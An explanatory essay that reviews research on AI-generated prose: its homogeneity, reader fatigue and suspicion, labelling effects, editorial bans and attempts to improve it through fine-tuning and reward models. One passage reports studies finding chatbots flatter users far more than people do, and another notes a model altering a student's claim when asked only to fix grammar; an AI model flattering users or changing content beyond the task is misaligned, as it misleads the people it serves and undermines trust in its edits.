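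In all four fields, words began to lengthen faster and abstracts became harder to read by standard readability formulas. In artificial intelligence, the required reading level rose by about half a school grade per year on top of the earlier trend, mostly because of longer words. Sentences also began to vary less in how deeply their clauses nest. "Delve" rose and then fell back, so counting only famous AI words would have missed the longer-lasting changes. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute any of this to language models, since other things may have changed at about the same time.

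Kosch and colleagues found a different pattern in the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The prose there also became denser and harder to read, but the wording began to change before any author could have used a chatbot. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm didn't become more uniform. Shared phrasing between papers, the most direct test of sameness, began rising in 2021 but was back at its historical level by 2026. The researchers conclude that models sped up an old trend towards dense prose and that CHI papers did not become more alike.

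Part of the difference could be that abstracts are short and heavily edited, so a model may shape them more than the rest of a paper. The fields also differ, and researchers in artificial intelligence probably took up chatbots early. Present evidence better supports the claim that scientific prose has changed faster since 2022 than the claim that it has become uniform. The NLP papers show that one phrase can spread through a whole field, and the CHI papers show that this can happen while the writing as a whole stays varied.

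### How much sameness is normal

Human writing is formulaic too. Fairy tales, grant applications and obituaries each have standard openings. Boggia's human essayists used emphatic corrections more often than Claude did in journalism, fiction or encyclopedia articles. Readers also expect some formulas, and a recipe without a list of ingredients would annoy them. A count of repetition is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to human writing of the same kind, which Boggia and Druck provide and the Slop Ratio lacks.

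The prompt also affects how similar the texts are. Researchers often collect hundreds of answers to one request, and people would also write more alike if they all answered the same request than if they chose their own subjects. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that stories were more alike when the models had no pictograms to include, with an average similarity of 0.312 compared with 0.271 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Showing the pictograms as images instead of words made names less repetitive in four of the five model families that could read both. A user who supplies characters, a setting and a plot will get a less standard story than one who types "Tell me a story".

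This weakens the evidence from bare prompts but doesn't remove the problem. Many people type bare prompts, and in the experiment with student essays, the models moved 86 different drafts in the same direction even though each had its own feedback.

Models can also be too varied. Some of the models Skobelev and colleagues studied gave a wider range of programming solutions than people did, and the Claude models Boggia studied corrected themselves too seldom in informal answers. Sameness therefore depends on the model, the task and the feature being counted.

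Perhaps the fairest human comparison for a model is a single author. Novelists have favourite names, plots and turns of phrase, and a program can identify them by these habits, much as Sun's program identifies models. Judged as one writer, a model might not look unusually repetitive. But readers know which books a novelist wrote and can stop buying them. Abdulhai and colleagues count more than a billion people using language models each week, and many of those people publish the results under their own names, so a reader who avoids one of them will find the same habits in others.

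## Repeated exposure, fatigue and suspicion of machine authorship

An editor who reads thirty submissions a week sees these habits far more often than someone who asks a chatbot for an occasional email. If repetition alone can make a style unbearable, experts may dislike good prose because they have read so much like it.

### The case that the style is only overused

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee known online as roon argued that the models' style is basically fine and grates because people see so much of it. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a similar point, that people call something slop because it is common, not because it is bad. On this view, the thousandth page of ChatGPT's prose is as competent as the first, but by then the reader has seen the same turns of phrase too often. The same would happen with any author who wrote a billion people's emails.

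If roon and Ball are right, people who have read little AI text should not mind it. Any other style that became as common, even a great novelist's, should become just as irritating.

The ordinary readers in the blind tests fit the claim about newcomers fairly well, since they liked the prompted models' prose or had no preference. The critics fit it less well. Those who compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker* favoured the AI text only 2.2 per cent of the time, and the models dated from 2023 or earlier, when hardly anyone had read enough AI fiction to be tired of it. A style can be serviceable and still lose to *The New Yorker*, but these experts saw a large difference in quality before repetition could have had much effect.

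The imitation experiment is a weaker test because its expert judges had probably read far more ChatGPT prose than the average person. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, all 28 had taught writing to undergraduates, and one often edited high-school essays and felt able to pick out the AI-generated ones. The gap between experts and ordinary readers could therefore reflect training, exposure or both.

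The repeated-exposure hypothesis is more plausible if it covers everything a person has read, not only AI text. A feeling that "settles over" a character "like a heavy blanket" was a cliché long before chatbots existed. Professional readers have met such phrases more often than anyone else, so a model that relies on them will bore professionals first, even those who have never seen a chatbot. This could explain the critics' votes in 2023. But the creative writers who edited AI paragraphs corrected unnecessary exposition about as often as clichés, and a reader doesn't need to have read widely to notice that a sentence repeats the one before it.

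After fine-tuning on a novelist's books, GPT-4o no longer wrote in its usual style, and the experts' preference reversed, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI text, and it flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, those that Pangram scored as more obviously AI won fewer votes on quality, and the drop came mainly from the MFA readers. The hypothesis predicts this too, but the same pattern would arise if the marks that Pangram picks up are ordinary faults, or if the experts recognised a machine's work and voted against it.

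There is less evidence on whether any dominant style would grate. Some of the expert judges Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed complained that their own training produces such a style. One said that MFA programmes push students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way", and another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of those programmes. These readers had spent years among workshop prose, yet they still preferred the writers from the workshops to the prompted models. Those writers were imitating fifty different authors, though, so their excerpts may not have sounded much like workshop prose.

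### What repetition does to liking

Psychologists have studied repetition for decades, mostly with pictures, sounds and made-up words. They call people's tendency to like something more after meeting it repeatedly the "mere exposure effect". *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 experiment in which James Cutting briefly showed psychology students slides of Impressionist paintings, and showed lesser-known paintings four times as often as famous ones. These students then preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the slides.

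The effect has a limit. Psychologists who pooled 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking usually rises with repetition and then falls. The simplest curve of this shape is

L(n) = L₀ + bn − cn²

where n is the number of encounters, L₀ is the liking at the start, and b and c are positive. Liking peaks after b/2c encounters and is back where it started after b/c. If it peaks at the 15th encounter, the 31st leaves a person liking the thing less than they did at the beginning. These numbers are an illustration, but they are not far from the evidence. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of invented news media and voting, experiments reliably find an increase after about ten presentations, and for some kinds of material the effect reverses, especially after 30 or more.

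The curve can explain why people who rate answers for preference training lean towards familiar text, while editors complain that it is tiresome. A rater who compares two endings once is probably still on the rising part of the curve, but an editor who has seen the same ending in forty submissions is on the falling part.

The effect of repetition also depends on whether people are judging what they see. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* distinguishes two lines of research. Ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, but liking tends to rise when they first see the images without judging them and give an opinion later. Editors judge everything they read, whereas most people skim an AI-written email without judging its style, so the same amount of AI prose may tire an editor sooner.

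Repetition may also affect good and bad work differently. Meskin and colleagues showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose glowing cottages critics despise. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, but this did not happen with Millais's. If prose works the same way, Ball's contrast between the common and the bad does not hold, since a common style would grate partly because it is bad.

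Two painters are a small basis for that conclusion, and the way the researchers chose their next test raises a further problem. They considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose crude technique critics had remarked on, as another example of bad art. They dropped the paintings after coming to like them, reasoning that they would have liked bad paintings less. If researchers remove every bad work that people come to like, the theory can never fail. Music also provides some evidence against the theory. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* tested whether people would tire of simple pieces and warm to complex ones, and found that liking rose for both.

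None of these experiments closely resembles reading AI prose. They repeat the same painting or piece of music, while a model repeats phrases, names and plots in otherwise new texts. A reader may tire of a sentence pattern after five essays or only after hundreds.

### Following the same readers over time

The best test would measure how much the same people like AI prose before and after months of reading it, but no such study seems to have been published. The nearest is a month-long experiment run with OpenAI and described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants talked to a chatbot every day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. In two earlier laboratory experiments, people who had shared their feelings with an AI once were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The month-long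 study was meant to find out whether such a change lasts. It concerns whom people want to talk to, and people can keep confiding in a chatbot whose prose they find tedious.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) looked for fatigue within a single session. Judges compared pairs of texts and guessed which one a person had written with less help from AI. Their accuracy did not change across the early, middle and late thirds of their answers. But a session of an hour or so is weak evidence about whether someone gets tired of a style over a year.

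A proper test of roon's argument would not be difficult. Researchers could assign people who rarely use chatbots to read either one model's articles or articles by many human authors every day, and test everyone blind each month. If the readers of AI articles came to dislike that model's prose but still liked an unfamiliar model's, that would strongly support the argument. A third group could read only one human columnist, to test whether people tire of any style they read every day.

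### How frequent users learn to recognise AI text

Repeated exposure to AI-generated text has a clearer effect on whether readers recognise it than on whether they like it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words each. Half came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *Smithsonian Magazine*, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines and subheadings. The readers decided whether each article was written by a human or an AI, rated their confidence, marked the words that led them to that answer and explained it in a paragraph. They had no training and were not told which answers were right.

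The researchers began with five people of varied backgrounds, and one of them, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect at spotting AI articles. They then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did about as well. On the first 60 articles, these five frequent users correctly identified about 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones as AI. The other four from the original group, who rarely or never used chatbots for writing, identified 57 per cent and mislabelled about 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale against 4.39.

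The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on one of the 300 articles. Individual users were less reliable, and the table shows how often two of them recognised the AI articles in each batch of 30.

| AI articles written by | Majority of five | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
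| o1-pro | 96.7% | 90.0% | 16.7% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the signs of AI | 100% | 86.7% | 0% |

The second reader relied heavily on a list of suspicious words and had never used Claude, which tends to use different ones. The third took contractions and slang as proof of a human author, but o1-pro used plenty of both. Three other readers who had never used Claude identified Claude's articles almost perfectly, so some of what people learn from one model applies to others.

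People who seldom used chatbots had mostly wrong theories about how to spot machine-written text, and were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone. Frequent users knew which fancy words models favour, and 53 per cent of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. They also noticed signs that take longer to learn, such as every quoted expert talking the same way.

The study is small and its groups were not random. People who edit AI text for a living may be more careful readers to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that using chatbots taught them to recognise AI text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants were told whether each guess was right. Participants generally found the AI texts easier to read, and they tended to assume that the more readable text in a pair was the human one. People who got no feedback made this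 mistake more often.

This undermines the assumption that literary people must be good at spotting AI. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) quotes Malin Hay's suggestion, on the *London Review of Books* blog, that literary editors may be the worst equipped to spot it. Russell and colleagues did not test literary editors, but Hay's reasoning is sound if such editors avoid chatbots. An inability to spot AI text also counts against explaining expert dislike as mere prejudice, because readers who don't know that a machine wrote a text can't dislike it for that reason.

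Readers who can recognise AI prose find reading harder work as a result. Jason Koebler, who wrote 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*, has complained of the "cognitive load" of working out whether each piece of text is real. This fatigue differs from boredom with a style. It would persist even if models wrote beautifully, and it makes human writing more tiring to read as well.

### The same text under different labels

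Researchers test how much the author's identity matters by showing people the same text with different labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write the story in the same styles, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better matched each style. One group saw no authors' names, one saw the right names, and one saw the names swapped. The researchers gave the same task to 13 language models. The table shows how often the people and the models chose the GPT-4 passage.

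| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, the same passages gained 13.7 percentage points when they were labeled as human-written. The models' bias was two and a half times as large, which matters to developers who use models as judges and tell them where a text came from.

The human label also named Queneau, so part of the effect on people may be respect for a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and got similar results, but only with the language models. Even so, correct labels moved people's choices only 7.5 points from the blind result. In the imitation experiment, the experts' majority verdicts on quality favoured the prompted models 38.7 points less often than the ordinary readers' verdicts did. If every expert had recognised every AI excerpt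 and reacted as the people who saw correct labels did, their reaction would explain about a fifth of that gap. However, experts may have stronger feelings about AI than the public, and nobody has run the labelling experiment on them.

The largest set of experiments on AI labels covers 16 studies and about 27,000 people. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran them between March 2023 and June 2024, and Michigan Ross summarises them in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. All the texts came from ChatGPT. In one experiment, some people were told that a poem was by ChatGPT and others that it was by "a poet". Across the 16 studies, telling people that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2 per cent on average. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced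 the penalty. They leave open whether it will last as AI writing becomes more common.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words, then told readers that the author was Claude, told them it was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", or named no author. The 254 people in the final analysis rated the human-labelled stories 4.72 out of 7 on average, the AI-labelled ones 4.52 and the unlabelled ones 4.37.

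The two studies conflict less than it seems. A drop from 4.72 to 4.52 is about 4 per cent, close to the 6.2 per cent in the larger study, and Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. However, their unlabelled stories scored lowest, which is hard to explain if the AI label lowered the scores. The average also hid a split between readers who were positive about AI, who recommended the AI-labelled stories much more warmly, and sceptics, who were the only ones to prefer the human label.

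Alex Danco of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, suspects that much of the stated dislike of AI writing is insincere. In *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, Danco (2026) calls this preference falsification, meaning that people say what they think others expect. This is plausible for the general public, since many people who would disapprove of AI writing choose it when they don't know a model wrote it. It doesn't explain the experts' votes against prompted models, because the experts voted blind and had no reason to pretend.

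### The argument from effort

Some people refuse to read AI text whatever its quality. Their slogan is "ai;dr", short for "AI; didn't read" and modeled on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). In *AI;DR*, Furze (2026) traces the slogan to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It spread in February 2026, after a safety researcher left Anthropic with a long public letter and a developer replied that it was both tl;dr and "kinda ai;dr". Two days later, a blog post entitled "ai;dr" reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. Its argument is a single question: why should anyone read what the writer couldn't be bothered to write?

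The argument is that readers can't know whether a text is worth their time until they have read it. The writer's effort used to be a sign that it was, because someone who had spent a day on an article presumably thought it worth a few minutes of other people's time. A chatbot lets a writer ask for those minutes with almost no effort. As Furze points out, tl;dr is a judgement about how much time a text takes to read, while ai;dr is about where the text came from.

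Readers connect AI with low effort. Todasco and Cesare asked people how long the author had spent on the story. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few enormous guesses, was 148 minutes for stories labelled as human and six minutes for the same stories labelled as AI. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. Among readers of the AI-labelled stories, the correlation was 0.37, so the estimates accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in enjoyment. But people may have assumed that a story took longer because they enjoyed it.

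In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, the penalty for AI authorship disappeared when they controlled for how much effort readers thought had gone into the text, and also when they controlled for how authentic it seemed. This supports the idea that people react partly to the effort they infer, though researchers would need to vary effort directly to be sure.

Effort is an unreliable guide to value. Few people mind that a computer produces train timetables, and ten years of work doesn't make a dull novel better. The argument for valuing writing by the effort behind it is strongest when readers can't easily judge the writing in advance, as with an essay, a job application or a letter of condolence. With a letter of condolence, the effort is much of what the recipient wants.

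Furze objects that readers can't see the writer's effort. A writer may supply the ideas and research, reject most of the model's suggestions and rewrite the rest, and a reader who spots one suspicious phrase will still dismiss the whole text. Furze compares this to an experiment in which Elizabeth Newton had people tap out well-known tunes for listeners to identify. The tappers, who could hear the music in their heads, expected listeners to succeed half the time, but the listeners identified only three of 120 tunes.

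### Whether anyone did the thinking

Eve Fairbanks also objects to AI prose because of how it is written. In The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026), she argues that difficulty is useful to a writer because it often means the idea is wrong. Fairbanks once tore up 90 per cent of a book manuscript after reaching a dead end, and thought the book much more honest afterwards. Ten years ago she couldn't find the words for an email to make up with a boyfriend, and later realized she didn't mean it. She writes that an AI would have finished the email and she would now be married to the wrong person.

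A chatbot removes this check because it seldom objects. Fairbanks cites a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study that found leading models affirmed what users said 49 per cent more than people did. The study's participants also rated the more flattering answers as better, so developers who train on ratings have little reason to make a model disagree more. Fairbanks thinks the resulting prose can't be argued with because there is no train of thought behind it.

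Her evidence for this last step is the conversation about the raccoon with the conference badge, in which ChatGPT could not sensibly explain its choice of words. The blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that a model asked for an explanation predicts what one would look like rather than reporting what led to the earlier sentence. The conversation therefore shows that the explanations are worthless, but it shows less about how the original phrase came about. People also invent reasons for their choices after the fact, though usually more plausible ones.

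The claim is also too broad. Some models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and a person can do the thinking and have a model write it up. Fairbanks is more convincing about the person who signs the text. If an author has never struggled with an argument, an editor who finds a gap in it can't ask what the author meant, because the author may not have meant anything in particular.

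### Prejudice and reasonable inference

A reader who distrusts AI text may be judging the machine or the care that went into the text. Judging the care can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that half of all articles come from careful writers, and that before chatbots, careful writers produced polished prose 90 per cent of the time and careless writers 20 per cent. A reader who saw a polished article could then be 82 per cent sure that its writer had taken care, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If chatbots let careless writers produce polished prose 90 per cent of the time too, the figure falls to 50 per cent, and polish is no longer evidence of care.

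Suppose that half of all articles come from careful writers and half from careless ones. Both groups use chatbots, but careful writers revise more, so they leave the marks of a model's default style in 20 per cent of their articles, compared with 60 per cent for careless writers. When the marks are present, the chance that the writer took care falls from 50 per cent to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but with figures like these even a reader with no feelings about machines would have good reason to be wary. A reader who assumed that every marked article was careless would be wrong about one in four.

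This suspicion differs from prejudice in how the reader responds to new evidence. If the reader checks several facts and they are all correct, that is better evidence of care than the style was, and a fair reader will revise their opinion. Someone who still dismisses the article is objecting to its origin. Whether suspicion is reasonable also depends on what the reader is judging. A writer's care bears on whether to trust a medical article, but not on which of two passages better imitates a sonnet, so the 13.7-point shift that Haverals and Martin found looks more like bias than sensible caution.

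Readers may also object to AI-generated text because it seems dishonest. The investor Paul Graham, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, says he has never knowingly finished reading an email that a person signed but AI wrote, because it feels like being lied to. He also concludes that the sender can't write well unaided. That may be wrong, but his complaint about dishonesty would apply even to an excellent email. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews several studies in which readers trusted an author less after learning that AI had contributed, even when the quality of the text had not changed. A label at the top would address Graham's complaint about dishonesty, but the research on labels suggests that readers would trust the author less.

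### Writers who learned that they had preferred AI

Chakrabarty and Dhillon studied how expert readers react when they learn that they preferred AI writing in blind comparisons. A few weeks after the imitation experiment, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers by video for an hour each. Each writer had received 15 pairs of excerpts beforehand. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI excerpt to that writer's own work. In the other five, the writer had chosen an AI excerpt over a colleague's.

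Many of the writers were shaken, and one asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" One was "pretty horrified", having expected to be better at recognising AI. Another had always trusted that people could tell human work from something manufactured. A third, who had felt confident about their imitation of the essayist Roxane Gay, began to doubt whether their own writing would ever be as good.

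Few of the writers decided that the excerpts were bad after all. They looked for other explanations, such as the vast amount of text the model had learned from, or the deadline and fee for their own versions. Several also changed their account of why writing matters. One described it as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which an author loses by handing the work to a model. Fairbanks makes a similar argument, but these writers had just learned that they liked the model's sentences.

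One writer said "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed by their own choices of AI text than by other people's. This is direct evidence that some experts care about human authorship for its own sake, but that preference did not stop this writer from choosing AI text in blind votes. The interviews also show that writers don't always recognize AI prose. Several thought they knew what it sounded like, and one remarked that the excerpts didn't fit that pattern.

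The writers saw only pairs that the AI had won, which made the results look worse for human writing than they were. A majority of experts had preferred the human text in nearly 83 per cent of the pairs involving prompted models. Seeing fifteen AI wins in a row would naturally make someone doubt their judgement. The seven writers who did not take part may also have felt differently, and the interviewer was one of the researchers who had designed the experiment.

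Most of the writers' suggestions for the future were about honesty. One argued that readers buy a book expecting "another mind at work" behind it and that publishers who conceal AI use deceive them. Another expected undisclosed use to become a taboo like plagiarism.

### What editors have done

Editors have to make decisions about individual texts, and their rules vary. *The Atlantic* allows its writers to use AI-generated text only if they identify it as such. The editor of the literary magazine EPOCH would like to promise readers that it will never publish AI text again, but believes there is no way to know whether a text is AI-generated and considers detection software unreliable.

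Hachette cancelled the novel *Shy Girl* over suspicions that its author had generated part of it with AI, as Read reports in *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?*. The *New York Times*, by contrast, had evidence of a specific failure when it dropped a freelancer whose AI-assisted book review had picked up elements of a review in *The Guardian*. An editor would punish that overlap whatever its cause.

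Acting on suspicion is risky even for a skilled reader. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are AI-written. A reader as skilled as the average frequent user in the study by Russell and colleagues would catch about 93 of the AI submissions but also accuse about 36 of the 900 honest writers, so about 28 per cent of the accusations would be false. Five such readers voting together accused none of the 150 human articles in the study, though 150 articles are too few to rule out a false-accusation rate of about 2 per cent. At the $2 a text that Russell and colleagues paid each reader, a panel of five would cost about $10 a submission, more than many small magazines could afford.

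Wikipedia restricts AI-generated text more than most publications do. In August 2025 its English-language editors allowed the rapid deletion of suspected AI articles, after one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In March 2026 they banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Contributors may still use a model to copy-edit their own writing or translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

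The rule is mainly a response to invented references and false statements, rather than to style. Volunteers had found that these took far longer to check than to produce, and they think AI text often violates the site's core content policies. Wikipedia's catalogue of the signs of AI writing warns that none of them proves a text is AI-generated, because models learned them all from people. Some newer tools look for firmer evidence. Since September 2026, the English site has warned contributors who paste in text containing hidden data from a chatbot, and a separate filter looks for citations that may have come from AI.

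The exception for copy-editing is reasonable, but it depends on contributors reading what the model returns. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar of a student's essay, it reversed one of the student's claims.

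## Attempts to remove the faults

A ban like Wikipedia's keeps AI text off a site but does not improve the text. Attempts to improve it include training models on better writing, choosing among several drafts, rewording the prompt and editing the output by hand. Some of these remedies address faults within a single passage and others address repetition across many passages, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

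### Training on one author's books

In the imitation experiment, the expert readers rejected GPT-4o's prose at first, but preferred it after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a novelist's complete works. The model learned to reconstruct the novelist's passages from summaries of scenes, and could then write a new scene from a new summary.

Training made three passes through most authors' books, but only one through those of Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Salman Rushdie and Haruki Murakami, because they have written more.

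Before readers saw the model's excerpts, the researchers regenerated any that left out part of the scene or copied the author's wording, then used GPT-4o to correct grammar, typing errors and awkward constructions. The human excerpts seem to have had no such editing, since one imitation of Tony Tulathimutte still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing". The editing may have gained the model a few close votes.

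Fine-tuning changed the prose well beyond copy-editing. In one scene, modelled on Han Kang's *The White Book*, a woman gives birth alone in winter. In GPT-4o's prompted version, steam rises from the water she is boiling "like the last prayers of the desperate". In the fine-tuned version, she "filled the biggest rice bowl with water" and put it on the gas burner. Putting a rice bowl on a burner is odd, but the reader now has an object and an action from which to infer her desperation.

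Fine-tuning cost $25 per million tokens, or between $22 and $273 per author, and generating 100,000 words cost another $3. The median total was $81. A manuscript of that length would cost $25,000 at the trained writers' rate of $75 for every 300 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare only the cost of raw text, leaving out the labour of planning the book, joining the passages and revising them. Training on more text cost more, but the amount of text available for an author had no detectable relationship with how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

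### Whether the clichés explain the experts' choices

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each excerpt consisted of clichés:

cliché density = (words in clichés ÷ words in the excerpt) × 100

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a definition and an example of a cliché and had it list the clichés in each excerpt. Models tend to list too many, so two of the researchers checked the lists separately and counted only the phrases they both accepted. Density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that are part of clichés, so a 400-word excerpt with four five-word clichés has a density of 5.

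Across 330 excerpts by people and models, cliché density correlated at 0.60 with the score from the AI detector Pangram. Fine-tuning cut Pangram's detection rate to almost zero, and GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91 per cent of the prompted excerpts but none of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't give the average cliché density before and after fine-tuning, so these results are only indirect evidence that it removed the clichés.

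They conclude that the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removed such marks. In the prompted arm, an excerpt with a Pangram score of 0.1 had a 69 per cent chance of winning an expert's vote on quality, while one with a score of 0.9 had a 31 per cent chance. But most of the human excerpts scored about 0 and most of the prompted ones about 1, so the score mainly separated human from model writing, and much of this result repeats the finding that the experts preferred the human excerpts.

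The researchers also estimated how much of the link between detection scores and expert choices clichés could explain. They multiplied the association between clichés and the scores by the association between clichés and the choices, then compared the product with the whole link. In the prompted arm, clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link, and the three style features tested, including clichés, accounted for 25.4 per cent together, which leaves about three-quarters unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés was 1.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, but by then the detector could hardly tell AI text from human text and there was little left to explain.

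Clichés, then, were probably a fairly small part of what the experts disliked. Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that the experts were also sensitive to over-explained emotions and unearned smoothness, which a count of stock phrases doesn't measure.

The correlation between the experts' judgments of style and quality also fell, from 0.64 in the prompted arm to 0.39 after fine-tuning. For the general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues think the experts had been noticing AI habits and marking the excerpts down on both style and quality. The experts may have done this because the habits are faults or because they reveal a machine. Fine-tuning removed the faults, the familiar voice and the signs of machine authorship together, so the experiment can't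 show which of the three had bothered the experts most. A more direct test would remove only the clichés from the prompted excerpts and ask the same readers to vote again.

### The author who was hard to imitate

Fine-tuning clearly failed to capture the style of one author, Tony Tulathimutte. Readers preferred the model's imitation of him to the human ones on style only 18 per cent of the time, although they preferred it on quality 55 per cent of the time. For every other author, readers preferred the model's imitations on style at least half of the time.

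Dhillon suggests two reasons. Tulathimutte has published only two books, which gave the model less to learn from, and his transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them bland. The first reason fits poorly with the study's finding that the amount of training text didn't matter, though it may matter below some minimum.

The 18 per cent figure is also limited evidence because it comes from 72 votes on a single machine excerpt, 63 of them cast by general readers. Three experts compared the quality of the same excerpt and one of the human versions, and all preferred the machine excerpt, mostly for its distinctive narrative voice. Another attempt by the same model might have done better or worse.

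The results for Ishiguro show the opposite pattern. Readers preferred the model's imitation for style 94 per cent of the time, but for quality only 49 per cent. A model can evidently imitate an author's style without writing a better passage than a trained writer.

### Learning from professional edits

Edited paragraphs come closer to the direct test, because they differ from the originals only where a professional changed something. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited.

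The 1,000 pairs of paragraphs set aside for training provided four examples each, or 4,000 in total. In two of the four, the model had to pick the better version, with the paragraphs in a different order each time. In the other two, it had to predict the score from 1 to 10 that a writer had given to one version. The best reward model was small by current standards, and it outperformed versions based on the much larger Llama 3.1.

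The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 judgments from five earlier collections. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it and three other systems agreed with the human verdict. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Texts in each pair | Reward model | Pangram | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human passage and an AI passage | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
| Stories of 1,500 to 3,000 words | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
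| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Two human passages | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Answers that Arena's users compared | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Average of the five | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 64.3 |

GPT-4o preferred the AI passage to the human one more than nine times in ten. The reward model's near-perfect score on the same pairs is not strong evidence that it can judge quality, because Pangram, which only detects AI text, scored 100. Without those pairs, the reward model's average falls to 68. Its lead over Pangram on edited paragraphs and on pairs of human passages is better evidence that it learned something about prose. On the human passages, though, it did no better than o3, a general-purpose reasoning model.

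The reward model predicted the votes of Arena's users no better than chance. That may be because experts and the crowd want different things, as in the blind tests, or because the votes are noisy.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to select revisions of new drafts. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to revise a draft in three steps, by marking the weak phrases, writing a replacement for each and swapping the replacements in. The model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them. The researchers discarded any that scored below the draft and kept the best.

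Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each of 100 drafts, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The first draft had an average rank of 2.26, a revision picked at random 2.09, and the highest-scoring revision 1.58. Revising alone helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from choosing among many attempts.

The writers agreed with the reward model on 66 per cent of comparisons. Agreement rose to 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point and fell to 55 per cent when they were within half a point of each other. The reward model is therefore much more useful for ruling out bad revisions than for choosing between two good ones.

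This remedy addresses the complaint that AI prose is worse line by line, and professionals confirmed that it helps. But they compared the revisions only with other machine versions, so the ranking doesn't show how close the best revisions came to good human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their method comes nowhere near expert quality.

### What editing phrases cannot supply

Another experiment in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* suggests why the method falls short. Several models wrote passages based on excerpts by 50 well-known authors, using prompts that either described the scene in about 30 words or gave 150 to 200 words of detail. The researchers scored the passages with a version of the reward model retrained with some human writing.

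With the short prompt, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while the original authors' median was 8.9. With the detailed prompt, the best models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 7.0. Trained writers who worked from the same details reached 8.6.

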